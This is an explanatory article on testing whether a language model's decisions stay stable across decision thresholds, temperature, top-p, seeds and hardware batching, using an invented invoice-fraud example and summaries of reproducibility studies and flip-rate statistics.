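# Testing Whether a Language Model's Conclusion Survives Changes in Decision Thresholds and Sampling Settings

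## What it means for a conclusion to be robust

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People now also use these models to make decisions, such as which of two answers is better, whether a robot should carry out an instruction, or which party should win a lawsuit. These decisions can change for reasons unrelated to the case. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three leading models of 2024 the same 500 hard legal questions, repeating each question twenty times in identical words. All three models changed which party they favoured on some questions, from about a tenth of the questions for the most consistent model to half for the least consistent.

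A conclusion is robust if it stays the same when things irrelevant to the case change. It may still change when someone requires stronger evidence, but only in the direction that the stricter requirement implies.

The conclusion is the decision extracted from a model's reply, such as "party 1 should win". Extracting it can require a separate step. In the legal experiment, the models often wrote long analyses with headings, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme made a second call each time to ask which party should prevail. A run is one complete execution of a request, from the prompt to the conclusion. Two runs can reach the same conclusion with hardly a sentence in common. If two runs of the same case reach different conclusions, the conclusion has flipped.

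### From evidence to a decision

In an invented example, an accounts department asks a model whether to refer a set of invoices for fraud investigation. The supplier changed its bank details in March, and four of its invoices fall just under the amount that needs a manager's signature. However, the delivery notes match the orders. The model weighs this evidence and puts the probability of fraud at 0.72, which is its assessed support for the claim. The department refers any set with support of 0.70 or more, so the conclusion is "refer".

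The 0.70 is the decision threshold, the level of support at which the department accepts the claim. It is also called an evidence threshold when it is stated as the support required ("refer only if you are at least 70% sure").

A figure like 0.72 has to be obtained separately from the reply, either by asking the model or by counting votes over repeated runs. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its own earlier answer and has it choose among ten verbal bands, such as "Very good chance" for 0.7 to 0.8. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of when a robot should obey an instruction, combines a ten-run vote with graded scores, partly because such votes are often unanimous and so give little information about degrees of doubt. With either method, the number is reliable only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that about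 72% of the invoice sets that score 0.72 should turn out to be fraudulent.

Chance affects the analysis that leads to the number. The sampling settings (chiefly temperature, top-p, top-k and the random seed) govern how the model picks each next token, and an early word can change the rest of the analysis. The model might emphasise the new bank account in one run and give 0.74, then emphasise the delivery notes in another and give 0.69, without making a mistake in either. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the experiment of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found none of the analyses unsound; the models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next.

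The threshold is applied afterwards, at the comparison. A person or an institution chose it, and the invoices don't determine it. Legal standards of proof are thresholds of the same kind. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) explains that in US law "preponderance of the evidence" means a probability above 50% and "clear and convincing evidence" means substantially more. The same invoices would meet the lower standard and might well fail the higher one. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), an article on proof in court, treats the choice between such standards as a matter of policy, since probability theory can describe what follows from a standard but cannot explain why the law adopted it.

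The margin is the distance between the assessed support and the threshold. Here it is 0.02, and the run that produced 0.69 would have flipped the conclusion. If the department had set its threshold at 0.50, the margin would be 0.22 and all of these runs would result in "refer".

A model's conclusion can stay the same even when its probability changes. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, chose the same option in all three runs on 98% of 1,273 medical questions. Its probability for the chosen option stayed exactly the same on only 45% of them.

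A small change in scores can flip many decisions if many cases sit near the threshold. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) models a decision as whether an underlying score falls above or below a threshold. With the threshold at the median, a change of context that contributes 1% of the variance in scores flips 4.5% of the decisions, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%.

Margins also help predict flips in practice. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had models of Jev's type choose the better of two answers, then added irrelevant cues to the prompt, such as a claim that most people prefer one of them. With two options the threshold is 0.5, so they measured the margin from there. Pooled across most of their tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Two kinds of cue, an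 emotional tone and an invented citation attached to the better answer, flipped even confident verdicts, since a wide margin offers less protection against a cue that moves the score a long way.

### Tolerance and the undecided band

Some people find it more natural to state how much error they can accept than to set a threshold. This uncertainty tolerance is the largest chance of error at which a conclusion may still be drawn. In a yes-or-no case, it is one minus the threshold. If the support for fraud is *p*, the claim "these invoices are fraudulent" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so accepting it only when *p* is at least the threshold *t* keeps the chance of error at or below 1 − *t*. A threshold of 0.80 is therefore equivalent to a tolerance of 0.20.

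The tolerance in this simple rule applies only to a "yes" answer. At a threshold of 0.80, the department does not refer the invoices, although they are still more likely to be fraudulent than honest. "Do not refer" then means that the claim of fraud did not meet the standard, and it would be a serious mistake to read it as a finding that the invoices are honest.

If the department wants the same protection for a finding of honesty, it needs a rule with three outcomes. The department accepts the claim of fraud when *p* is at least *t*, rejects it when *p* is at most 1 − *t*, and leaves the case undecided otherwise. For thresholds above 0.5, the undecided band has width 2*t* − 1, and the model should abstain, or withhold a conclusion, on cases inside it. Coverage is the share of cases on which the model does not abstain. In the invoice case, with the support held at 0.72, the claim of fraud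 is accepted at thresholds above 0.5 and up to 0.72, and the model abstains at higher ones.

| Threshold | Tolerance | Margin | Yes-or-no rule | Three-way rule | Undecided band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | refer | fraudulent | none |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.02 | refer | fraudulent | between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 | do not refer | undecided | between 0.20 and 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.23 | do not refer | undecided | between 0.05 and 0.95 |

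The two edges of the band need not be symmetric. Derner uses a general three-way model by Yao, which has one threshold for accepting and another for rejecting, both based on how bad each error is. When an instruction is either clear or unsafe, his robot acts only if the probability of "clear" exceeds 18/19, or about 0.95. It refuses below 2/5 and asks a question in between. The upper threshold is so high because acting on an unsafe instruction is far worse than asking an unneeded question.

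Not every institution allows an undecided band. A court has to decide the case, and *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes how rules on the burden of proof settle which party bears the consequences of an unproven fact. Similarly, if an accounts department has a standing rule to pay whatever it cannot show to be fraudulent, its three outcomes become two for purposes of referral.

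### Stability is none of its neighbours

Stability is the share of repeated runs of one case that give the most common conclusion. If we run the invoice request twenty times and fourteen runs give "refer", the stability is 70%.

Confidence is the probability the model assigns to a single answer, while stability is how consistently it gives the same answer over many runs. If a model puts the support for fraud at 0.72 on every run and the threshold is 0.70, its conclusion is 100% stable, but its confidence in fraud is still only 72%.

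A conclusion can be robust without being accurate. When Lukassen and colleagues sent a set of general user questions to Kev 4B twice, the model gave the same verdicts both times but picked the answer labelled as better on only 65% of the questions. Confidence was no better a guide to accuracy, since another model they tested, Solar Decide, was 90% sure on average and right in 67% of cases. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that two sets of answers can be equally accurate, each half right, without agreeing on a single question.

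Robustness to rewording is the property people most easily confuse with stability. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selecting genes from experimental data returned the same sets on every repetition, but small changes in wording often produced very different sets. Some of those changes shifted the emphasis from statistical significance to effect size, which arguably changes the question too. Xie and Alanwar give a contrasting example, in which a model's grade for a student's answer stayed the same when they reworded the instruction but changed when the prompt also included other students' answers. Passing one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a conclusion will pass another.

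A model may reach the same conclusion consistently while other models disagree with it. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on applying written rules to Korean customer-support conversations. The models' agreement with themselves over three repetitions ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. When the models gave no reasons, the average kappa between models from different providers was 0.55 with the rules in Korean and 0.71 with the rules in English.

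### Where the threshold sits

"The threshold was 0.8" can describe three quite different arrangements, and changing the number has different effects in each.

A decision threshold can be stated in the model's instructions. Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), suggest adding to each question a sentence that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident". The model then has to estimate its confidence, compare the estimate with *t* and act on the result, all in one run. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds the stated threshold. An observer sees only the reply, so a refusal to answer might result from this comparison or merely from being told that refusing is allowed. Moon adds that the stated number could itself shift the model's estimate.

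With an external threshold, the model returns a score and a separate program applies the cut-off. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this approach among other formats, with the model giving a probability of "yes" and a fixed rule cutting it at 0.5. If the stored score for the invoices is 0.72, the department can try every threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 without running the model again, and the conclusion will change exactly once, when the threshold passes 0.72. The outcome is predictable, but it is no evidence that the model can follow a standard. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train the model to do so, adapting its decision to answer or abstain without an outside rule.

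The evaluator's scoring can also set the decision threshold. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and an abstention scores zero, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above 0.75. If the model isn't told about this scoring, its conclusions stay the same and only its marks change. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instruction to match the penalty, and they note that a threshold of *t* = 0 amounts to ordinary right-or-wrong grading, in which guesses are never penalized. A test that changes the penalty but not the instruction measures whether the model's existing behavior happens to suit the new scoring.

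### What should stay put and what may move

Robustness can be checked with two kinds of test that *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted from software engineering. An invariance test changes something irrelevant in the input, which should leave the output the same. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline should not alter whether a program reads the tweet as positive or negative, yet Google's commercial analyser failed on 20.8% of such swaps. A directional expectation test changes something relevant, which should move the output in one direction only. Adding "You are lame" to the tweet, for instance, should never make it score as more positive. Both tests compare the program's outputs with one another and need no answer key, so they can be used in a case like the invoices, where nobody may ever learn the right answer.

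A change in sampling settings requires an invariance test. The random seed carries no information about the supplier, so the model should reach the same conclusion with any seed.

When the threshold changes, the test should check which way the conclusion moves. If the threshold rises, "refer" may change to "do not refer", or to "undecided" under the three-way rule. Neither of those may change to "refer", because invoices that fell short at 0.70 cannot qualify at 0.90 on the same evidence. Moon derives two checks from this for models that may abstain. Coverage must not rise with the threshold, and a model that abstains on a question at one threshold must not answer it at a higher one.

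Both checks assume that the model's estimate does not depend on the threshold. A model must pass both to comply, but passing is not sufficient, because a model that ignores the threshold also passes. Cases whose support lies between two thresholds are a harder test, since the conclusion should change from one threshold to the other. With support of 0.72, the conclusion about the invoices should change between thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80 but stay the same between 0.50 and 0.70.

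Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, make a similar distinction for data analysis, with different names. They use "robustness" for results that hold across defensible choices of method, even though those choices could legitimately have changed the answer, and "integrity" for results that hold when only the framing changes. In their sense, setting a threshold is a defensible choice of method, but picking a random seed is not.

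The two tests can interfere with each other. Suppose a model assesses the support at 0.69 in a run with a threshold of 0.70 and declines to refer. In the next run, with a threshold of 0.71, it assesses the support at 0.74 and refers. Raising the threshold should never change a decision from not referring to referring, yet the decision changed that way even though the model applied the threshold correctly in each run. With only one run per threshold, nobody could distinguish this from a model misreading the instruction.

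## Why identical requests can give different conclusions

To add each token to a reply, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model turns these scores into probabilities and picks one token. The model then computes new scores with that token included in the text, so an early word can change the rest of an analysis.

Two runs of the same request may differ because the model picks tokens at random or because its scores for the possible tokens vary slightly between runs. Sampling settings control only how tokens are picked, so the conclusion can still change after a tester removes all randomness from that step.

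### Temperature

Temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the likelier tokens. At temperature *T*, a token with the logit *y*ᵢ has the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*y*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*y*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a model is about to analyze the accounts department's invoices. At temperature 1, it has a 0.60 probability of starting with the new bank account and a 0.40 probability of starting with the delivery notes. Dividing the logits by the temperature, *T*, has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, and squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. At a temperature of 2, the power is 1/2, and the rescaled probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45.

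The more likely opening has the higher probability at every temperature, but the gap widens as the temperature falls. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

Higher temperatures bring more flips in practice. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined whether models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse requests on safety grounds. The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a similar check in which a model graded 30 replies from other models, scoring each reply five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The averaged scores ranked the replies about equally well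 at all three temperatures, so the extra randomness mattered mainly for anyone relying on a single score.

### Top-p, top-k and seeds

Top-k and top-p sampling remove unlikely tokens before the software picks one. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The software then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

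If four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, a top-k of 2 keeps the first two and rescales them to 0.625 and 0.375. A top-p of 0.90 keeps three, because the first two add up to only 0.80. At another point in the same reply, where one token has a probability of 0.95, a top-p of 0.90 keeps only that token. A top-k of 1 always keeps only the most likely token, which is the same as greedy decoding.

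The random seed is the starting value for the random number generator, and the same seed produces the same numbers in the same order. Suppose the first number, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.595, and the probability of opening with the bank account is 0.60. The software opens with the bank account whenever the number is below that probability, so every run with this seed will do so as long as the probability stays at 0.60. If rounding lowers the probability to 0.59 in a later run, the same seed will lead to the delivery notes.

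Fixing the seed is useful for reproducing a run that went wrong, but it is a poor way to test a conclusion because it repeats the same draw. Testing whether the conclusion depends on chance requires many different seeds. The seed has no effect under greedy decoding, which doesn't choose tokens at random.

### How temperature zero can repeat a minority conclusion

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model output the most likely next token at each step. The resulting answer can differ from the one the model gives most often when sampled, though people often use this setting on the assumption that the two are the same.

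Suppose the model can open its analysis of the invoices in three ways. Opening A discusses the new bank account, has a probability of 0.40 and always leads to "yes, refer". Opening B discusses the delivery notes (probability 0.35) and opening C discusses the supplier's long record with the company (probability 0.25). Both always lead to "no". Greedy decoding picks A every time, so the conclusion is always "yes", but at temperature 1, 60% of runs conclude "no".

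The other settings shift the balance too. The table applies each one to the choice of opening:

| Sampling settings | Runs concluding "yes" | Runs concluding "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 37% | 63% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 46% | 54% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 58% | 42% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 1 with top-p 0.7 | 53% | 47% |

The majority changes from "no" to "yes" when the temperature falls to about 0.38. It also changes at temperature 1 if the tester sets top-p to 0.7. Openings A and B have a combined probability of 0.75, which already exceeds that limit, so the software drops C and the "no" conclusions that follow it.

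A tester who ran this request twenty times at temperature zero would find 100% stability and might call the conclusion robust. The same request fails an invariance test across temperatures, but that failure doesn't show whether the invoices should be referred.

The example is simpler than a real reply, where the temperature affects every token and the opening rarely settles the conclusion completely. The mismatch arises because several analyses lead to the same conclusion and split its probability among them. If the model had to give "yes" or "no" as its first token, greedy decoding would pick the more probable conclusion, but the model would reach it without writing an analysis first.

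### Why temperature zero still varies

A model can answer identical requests differently even under greedy decoding, which in theory should give the same reply every time. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with the temperature at 0, top-p at 1 and a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and the worst run.

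Answer stability depended heavily on the task. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions in a logic puzzle set, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. It never worded all ten replies to a mathematics question identically. Longer replies tended to have less stable answers, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance for two runs to diverge.

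These models are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The more lasting result came from a side experiment in which Atil and colleagues ran the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, on their own processors without the usual techniques for speeding it up. Its replies to repeated requests were identical. This suggested that the way commercial services run models was a source of the variation, although the team could only speculate about the mechanism.

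#### Rounding and batches

The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model's logits come from a huge number of these additions.

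*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that the order in which graphics processors (GPUs) finish their calculations is not the main reason identical requests give different conclusions. Many engineers had blamed this order because a GPU does many calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. But repeating one typical calculation 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

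The post instead attributes the problem to batching. To save time, a service processes requests from many users together in a batch. The batch size affects how the software splits up its sums, which changes the order of the additions. Users can't control how busy the service is, so the rounding errors look random to them. The same problem would arise on ordinary processors.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the calculation routines with ones that give the same result for any batch size, all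 1,000 replies were identical.

Since Queens is part of New York City, this first divergence did not change any fact, and the experiment measured only wording. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports a comparable test on conclusions. The models had to classify a requirement as "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" based on public documents about blood glucose meters. Suzuki sent 70 such requests from eight senders at once to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model on his own server, and repeated each request five times. With ordinary routines, the wording varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the conclusion varied on 5, while neither varied with batch-invariant routines.

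Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic system for this kind of assessment, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results yet. But his on-and-off comparison changed only one thing on one server, and its results agree with the explanation from Thinking Machines Lab.

#### Which tokens are at risk

Rounding errors are tiny, and most don't change which token the model picks. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much these errors shift the probabilities of individual tokens. They ran four open-weight models on several types of GPU, in batches of 2 to 16 requests, and compared repeated runs for as long as their text stayed the same. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, by similar amounts across that range, while those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less. The pattern was similar for every model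 and GPU.

At temperature zero, a shift in token probabilities matters only if it changes which token is most probable. A token with a probability of 0.80 is fairly safe, since no other token can have more than 0.20. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a small shift is enough to swap them. The gap between the top two tokens is like the margin between assessed support and a decision threshold, except that it applies at every token of the reply. At higher temperatures, any shift slightly changes each token's chance of being picked, even when the gap is large.

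Fu and colleagues conclude that models probably differ in repeatability because some more often assign a high probability to a single next token or write shorter replies, not because some have more numerical noise. They also suggest that a tester might estimate a reply's exposure to this noise from the token probabilities of a single run. This would avoid many repeated runs, but it would count a near-tie between two phrasings as exposure even if both led to the same conclusion.

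#### Hardware and model updates

Batch-invariant routines make a model repeatable only on a fixed set-up. Suzuki ran his whole assessment system on a different type of GPU with the same software and settings, and 34 of 776 conclusions changed. Some changed because earlier stages of the system had selected different passages from the documents. The model received the same prompt on both GPUs in 650 cases, and 30 of those conclusions changed. A second run on the new type of GPU exactly matched the first run on it, so the differences came from the change of hardware.

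Repeatable runs are also slower. In the test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero, so users can reproduce a randomly sampled run from its seed.

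On a hosted service, the customer can't see which hardware handles a request or whether the provider has changed something since the day before. The provider can also alter a model without changing its name. Repeating a request within one afternoon may not reveal any of the variation these differences cause.

### Same-day and next-day repeats on current services

Suzuki also sent his 70 requests to fourteen commercial deployments. These were seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each accessed in two ways, such as through the developer's own service and through a cloud platform. He sent each request to every deployment five times on one day and five times on the next. He asked for temperature 0 and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted them.

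Within the first day, ten of the fourteen deployments changed their conclusion on at least one request. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra changed its conclusion on 6 of the 70 requests through OpenAI's own service and on 10 through Microsoft's Azure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 changed on 11 and 10 through the two services tested. The highest count was 18, for GPT-6 Luna through Azure.

Comparing the two days added two deployments to the list, both Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, accessed by different routes. On every request, each deployment reached the same conclusion in all five runs within a day, so a one-day test would have found these conclusions stable. But the conclusion changed between the days on one request by one route and on two by the other. The wording also varied far more between the days than within them, although the model's name stayed the same. Suzuki could observe the services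 only from outside, so he does not explain these differences.

The service used to send the requests made a difference for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was the only one that actually ran at temperature 0 and without a separate reasoning step. Through Anthropic's own service, it changed its conclusion on 4 of the 70 requests and its wording on 31. Through Amazon's cloud platform, it changed no conclusions and varied its wording on only 2. The difference in conclusions could easily be chance, but the difference in wording is too large for that.

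A model can also keep its conclusion but cite different evidence for it. Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's service, cited different passages on 23 requests, about twice the number on which its conclusion changed. For someone who has to check the model's work, a change in evidence may matter as much as a change in conclusion.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers between runs. *MemCode* (2026), which presents a memory system for AI agents, reports six runs of the same 1,540 questions with GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero. The number of correct answers ranged only from 1,199 to 1,212. These totals don't show how many answers changed, because two runs can get the same number right on different questions.

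### A grader at the default temperature

Some variation occurs simply because nobody set the temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source program from Japan's AI Safety Institute for testing the safety of AI systems. The program uses a language model to grade each reply as pass or fail. It called this grader without specifying a temperature or a seed, and the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0 without notice.

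On cases near the line between pass and fail, the grader's verdict changed between identical runs. For the least stable case, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs, close to what random verdicts would produce. A company may use such a verdict to decide whether to release a system, and a report based on one run would not show that the verdict was unstable.

Setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts more consistent but did not eliminate the variation. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers under several sampling settings. The verdict still changed in one or two of seven borderline cases even with top-k at 1, which forces greedy decoding. Because Tamba looked at borderline cases, these rates don't measure how often the grader changes its verdict on ordinary ones. The results do show that a tester has to record the sampling settings actually in force, including those the request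 didn't specify.

### Models without a temperature setting

Tamba's first remedy is no longer available for many current models. Anthropic had already withdrawn the temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and other developers have made similar changes. The table draws on the developers' documentation and on Suzuki's observations, which were made with reasoning at each provider's default. Reasoning here means the working a model writes before its reply, which Anthropic and Google call thinking.

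| Model | Response to a temperature setting | Can the user switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | rejects it | no |
| GPT-6 Luna | rejects it | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | rejects it | no |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | rejects it | yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | rejects some values | no |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash | ignores it | no, but it can be reduced |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | accepts zero | yes |

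Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Google ignores all three starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its future models will return an error if a request includes them. Google's documentation recommends adding explicit rules to the model's instructions to get more consistent results. That may well help, but it changes the request, so it can't replace a sampling test.

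Other models accept a temperature of zero only when reasoning is off. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, therefore omitted the temperature setting for several reasoning models but still listed their results under temperature zero, marked with an asterisk. A reader who overlooks the asterisk will mistake results from ordinary random sampling for results from greedy decoding.

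Switching reasoning off lets the tester control the temperature again, but the tester is then examining a different way of reaching the conclusion. It doesn't necessarily make the conclusion steadier either. Suzuki repeated his requests with reasoning at the lowest setting on eight deployments, and the number of requests with a changed conclusion rose on seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's service, the number rose from 14 to 42 of the 70 requests, although some of that rise may come from replies that hit the length limit before giving a usable answer.

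Without a temperature setting, a tester can't measure how the flip rate grows as sampling becomes more random, or compare the greedy conclusion with the majority of sampled ones, and so would miss a case like the three openings. It is also harder to identify what caused a flip. Any flips that remain at temperature zero must come from numerical differences or changes to the service, but flips on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 could also come from ordinary sampling.

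An ignored setting is more dangerous than a rejected one. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, so someone who runs it at 0, 0.5 and 1 will get three sets of results from identical sampling. The conclusions will look unaffected by temperature, even though its effect was never tested. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many developers, ignores the three settings for Claude Opus 4.7. Testers can check for this by including a request whose wording is known to vary a lot, such as one for a short story. If the stories are just as varied at temperature 0 as at 1, the setting probably has no effect.

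Testers of these models can still repeat a request at the provider's default settings, preferably over several days, and count how often each conclusion appears. This captures the variation customers face from all causes combined. To study the causes separately, testers need to run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where they control the temperature, the seed and the batches. Results from that setup may not carry over to the commercial model an organisation uses.

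## Measuring how often a conclusion changes between runs

A tester can repeat a request and count how often each conclusion appears. Several statistics can summarise these counts, and results that look steady by one can look unsteady by another.

### One table, several statistics

Suppose the accounts department has a model assess five sets of invoices and runs each request ten times.

| Invoice set | Runs concluding "refer" | Runs concluding "do not refer" | Stability | Pairwise agreement |
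|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 9 | 1 | 90% | 80% |
| C | 6 | 4 | 60% | 47% |
| D | 1 | 9 | 90% | 80% |
| E | 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| All sets | 26 | 24 | 88% | 81% |

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of runs that reach the same conclusion. Ten runs make 45 pairs. For set C, the six "refer" runs form 15 agreeing pairs and the four "do not refer" runs form 6, so 21 of the 45 pairs agree.

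Researchers also report a flip rate, but they calculate it in different ways. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses the share of runs that depart from the case's most common conclusion, which is one minus the stability. For the fifty runs in the table, that is 12%. *The Instability of Safety* uses the share of cases whose runs don't all reach the same conclusion, which is 60% for the same fifty runs. A third possibility is the probability that two runs of the same case disagree, which is 19% here.

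Even a careful author can confuse these definitions. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks, fifty times at temperature 1. The average flip rate, which is the chance that a run differs from the majority, was 13.6%. Yagubyan describes this as about one in seven verdicts changing on a rerun, but the chance that a rerun differs from the first run is higher, just as 19% is higher than 12% in the table.

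An average also doesn't show where the flips are. Set C accounts for four of the six minority runs in the table. In Yagubyan's experiment, half of the tasks had flip rates of at most 4% with one model and 6% with the other, but eight of the 29 exceeded 20% with each model. The highest rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% because the models could also declare a tie. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, so ordinary comparisons may flip less often. The order of the two answers also varied randomly between runs, so some flips may be due to order rather than sampling.

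How often a conclusion changes also depends on how many conclusions are permitted. *The Instability of Safety* sorts replies to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Over twenty runs, an average of 24.9% of requests received more than one label. For the same replies, the figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

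Measured stability tends to be too high when there are few runs. A single run always has a stability of 100%. If a model is equally likely to give either conclusion, its true stability is 50%, but its measured stability averages 69% over five runs and 59% over twenty. Pairwise agreement averages 50% for this model however many runs there are, so it is safer for comparing experiments with different numbers of runs.

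### When nearly all conclusions are the same

Two runs can agree by chance, and they will do so often if the model gives one conclusion most of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the average pairwise agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the table, 52% of all runs end in "refer", so two conclusions picked at random from the whole table would agree with probability 0.52² + 0.48², or about 0.501. Kappa is therefore (0.813 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or 0.63.

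Now suppose the conclusions in sets D and E are reversed, so that nine and ten runs conclude "refer". Each set is as stable as before, and the pairwise agreement is still 81%. But "refer" now makes up 88% of all conclusions, which raises the chance agreement to 0.79 and cuts kappa to 0.12. If 49 of the 50 runs concluded "refer", kappa would be slightly below zero. If all 50 did, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

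Kappa is low in these examples because nearly all the cases get the same conclusion, not because the model has become less repeatable. A low kappa can be a useful warning, since a model that refers every set of invoices without considering the evidence is perfectly stable. But it may only mean that the tester picked cases that nearly all deserve the same answer. Reporting kappa with the pairwise agreement and the share of each conclusion lets a reader see which explanation is possible.

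In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) had eight models judge whether replies on a Reddit debating forum would change the original poster's mind. They repeated the experiment three times with different seeds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest pairwise agreement, at least 96.2%, but its kappa was 0.888. GPT-4o-mini had a higher kappa, 0.900, with pairwise agreement of at least 94.2%. Since half of the replies had changed the poster's mind, Gemini's error rates imply that it answered "yes" about 80% of the time. Its runs would therefore have agreed fairly often by chance alone, and kappa corrects for chance agreement.

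Both of those models were steady by any measure, but MiniMax-M2.5's three runs all agreed on only 58.5% of the replies, even though Chen and colleagues had set the temperature to 0.1.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on the tester's aim, which may be to find out whether a conclusion ever changes. If each run independently gives one of two conclusions with probability *q* and the other with probability 1 − *q*, the tester will see no change across *n* runs with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ + *q*ⁿ. The table gives this probability.

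| Chance that a run gives the other conclusion | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 30% | 37% | 17% | 3% | under 1% |

Five runs will usually miss a minority conclusion that appears 10% of the time, and twenty runs will miss it about one time in eight. So the share of cases with at least one flip grows with the number of runs, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* reports a higher flip rate over all twenty runs than over the five runs at any one temperature, partly for this reason and partly because the twenty runs mix temperatures.

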